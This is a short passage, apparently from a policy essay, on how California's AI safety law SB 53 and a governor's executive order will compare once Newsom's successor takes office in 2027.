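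California will soon provide a better comparison. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will inherit both SB 53 and the September executive order, under which agencies have been working on stricter rules. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. Under the new governor, both policies will be subject to the same companies and events, but the governor can revoke the order unilaterally and needs the legislature to repeal SB 53. The comparison will still be imperfect, because the order contains ideas that were too controversial to become law in 2024.
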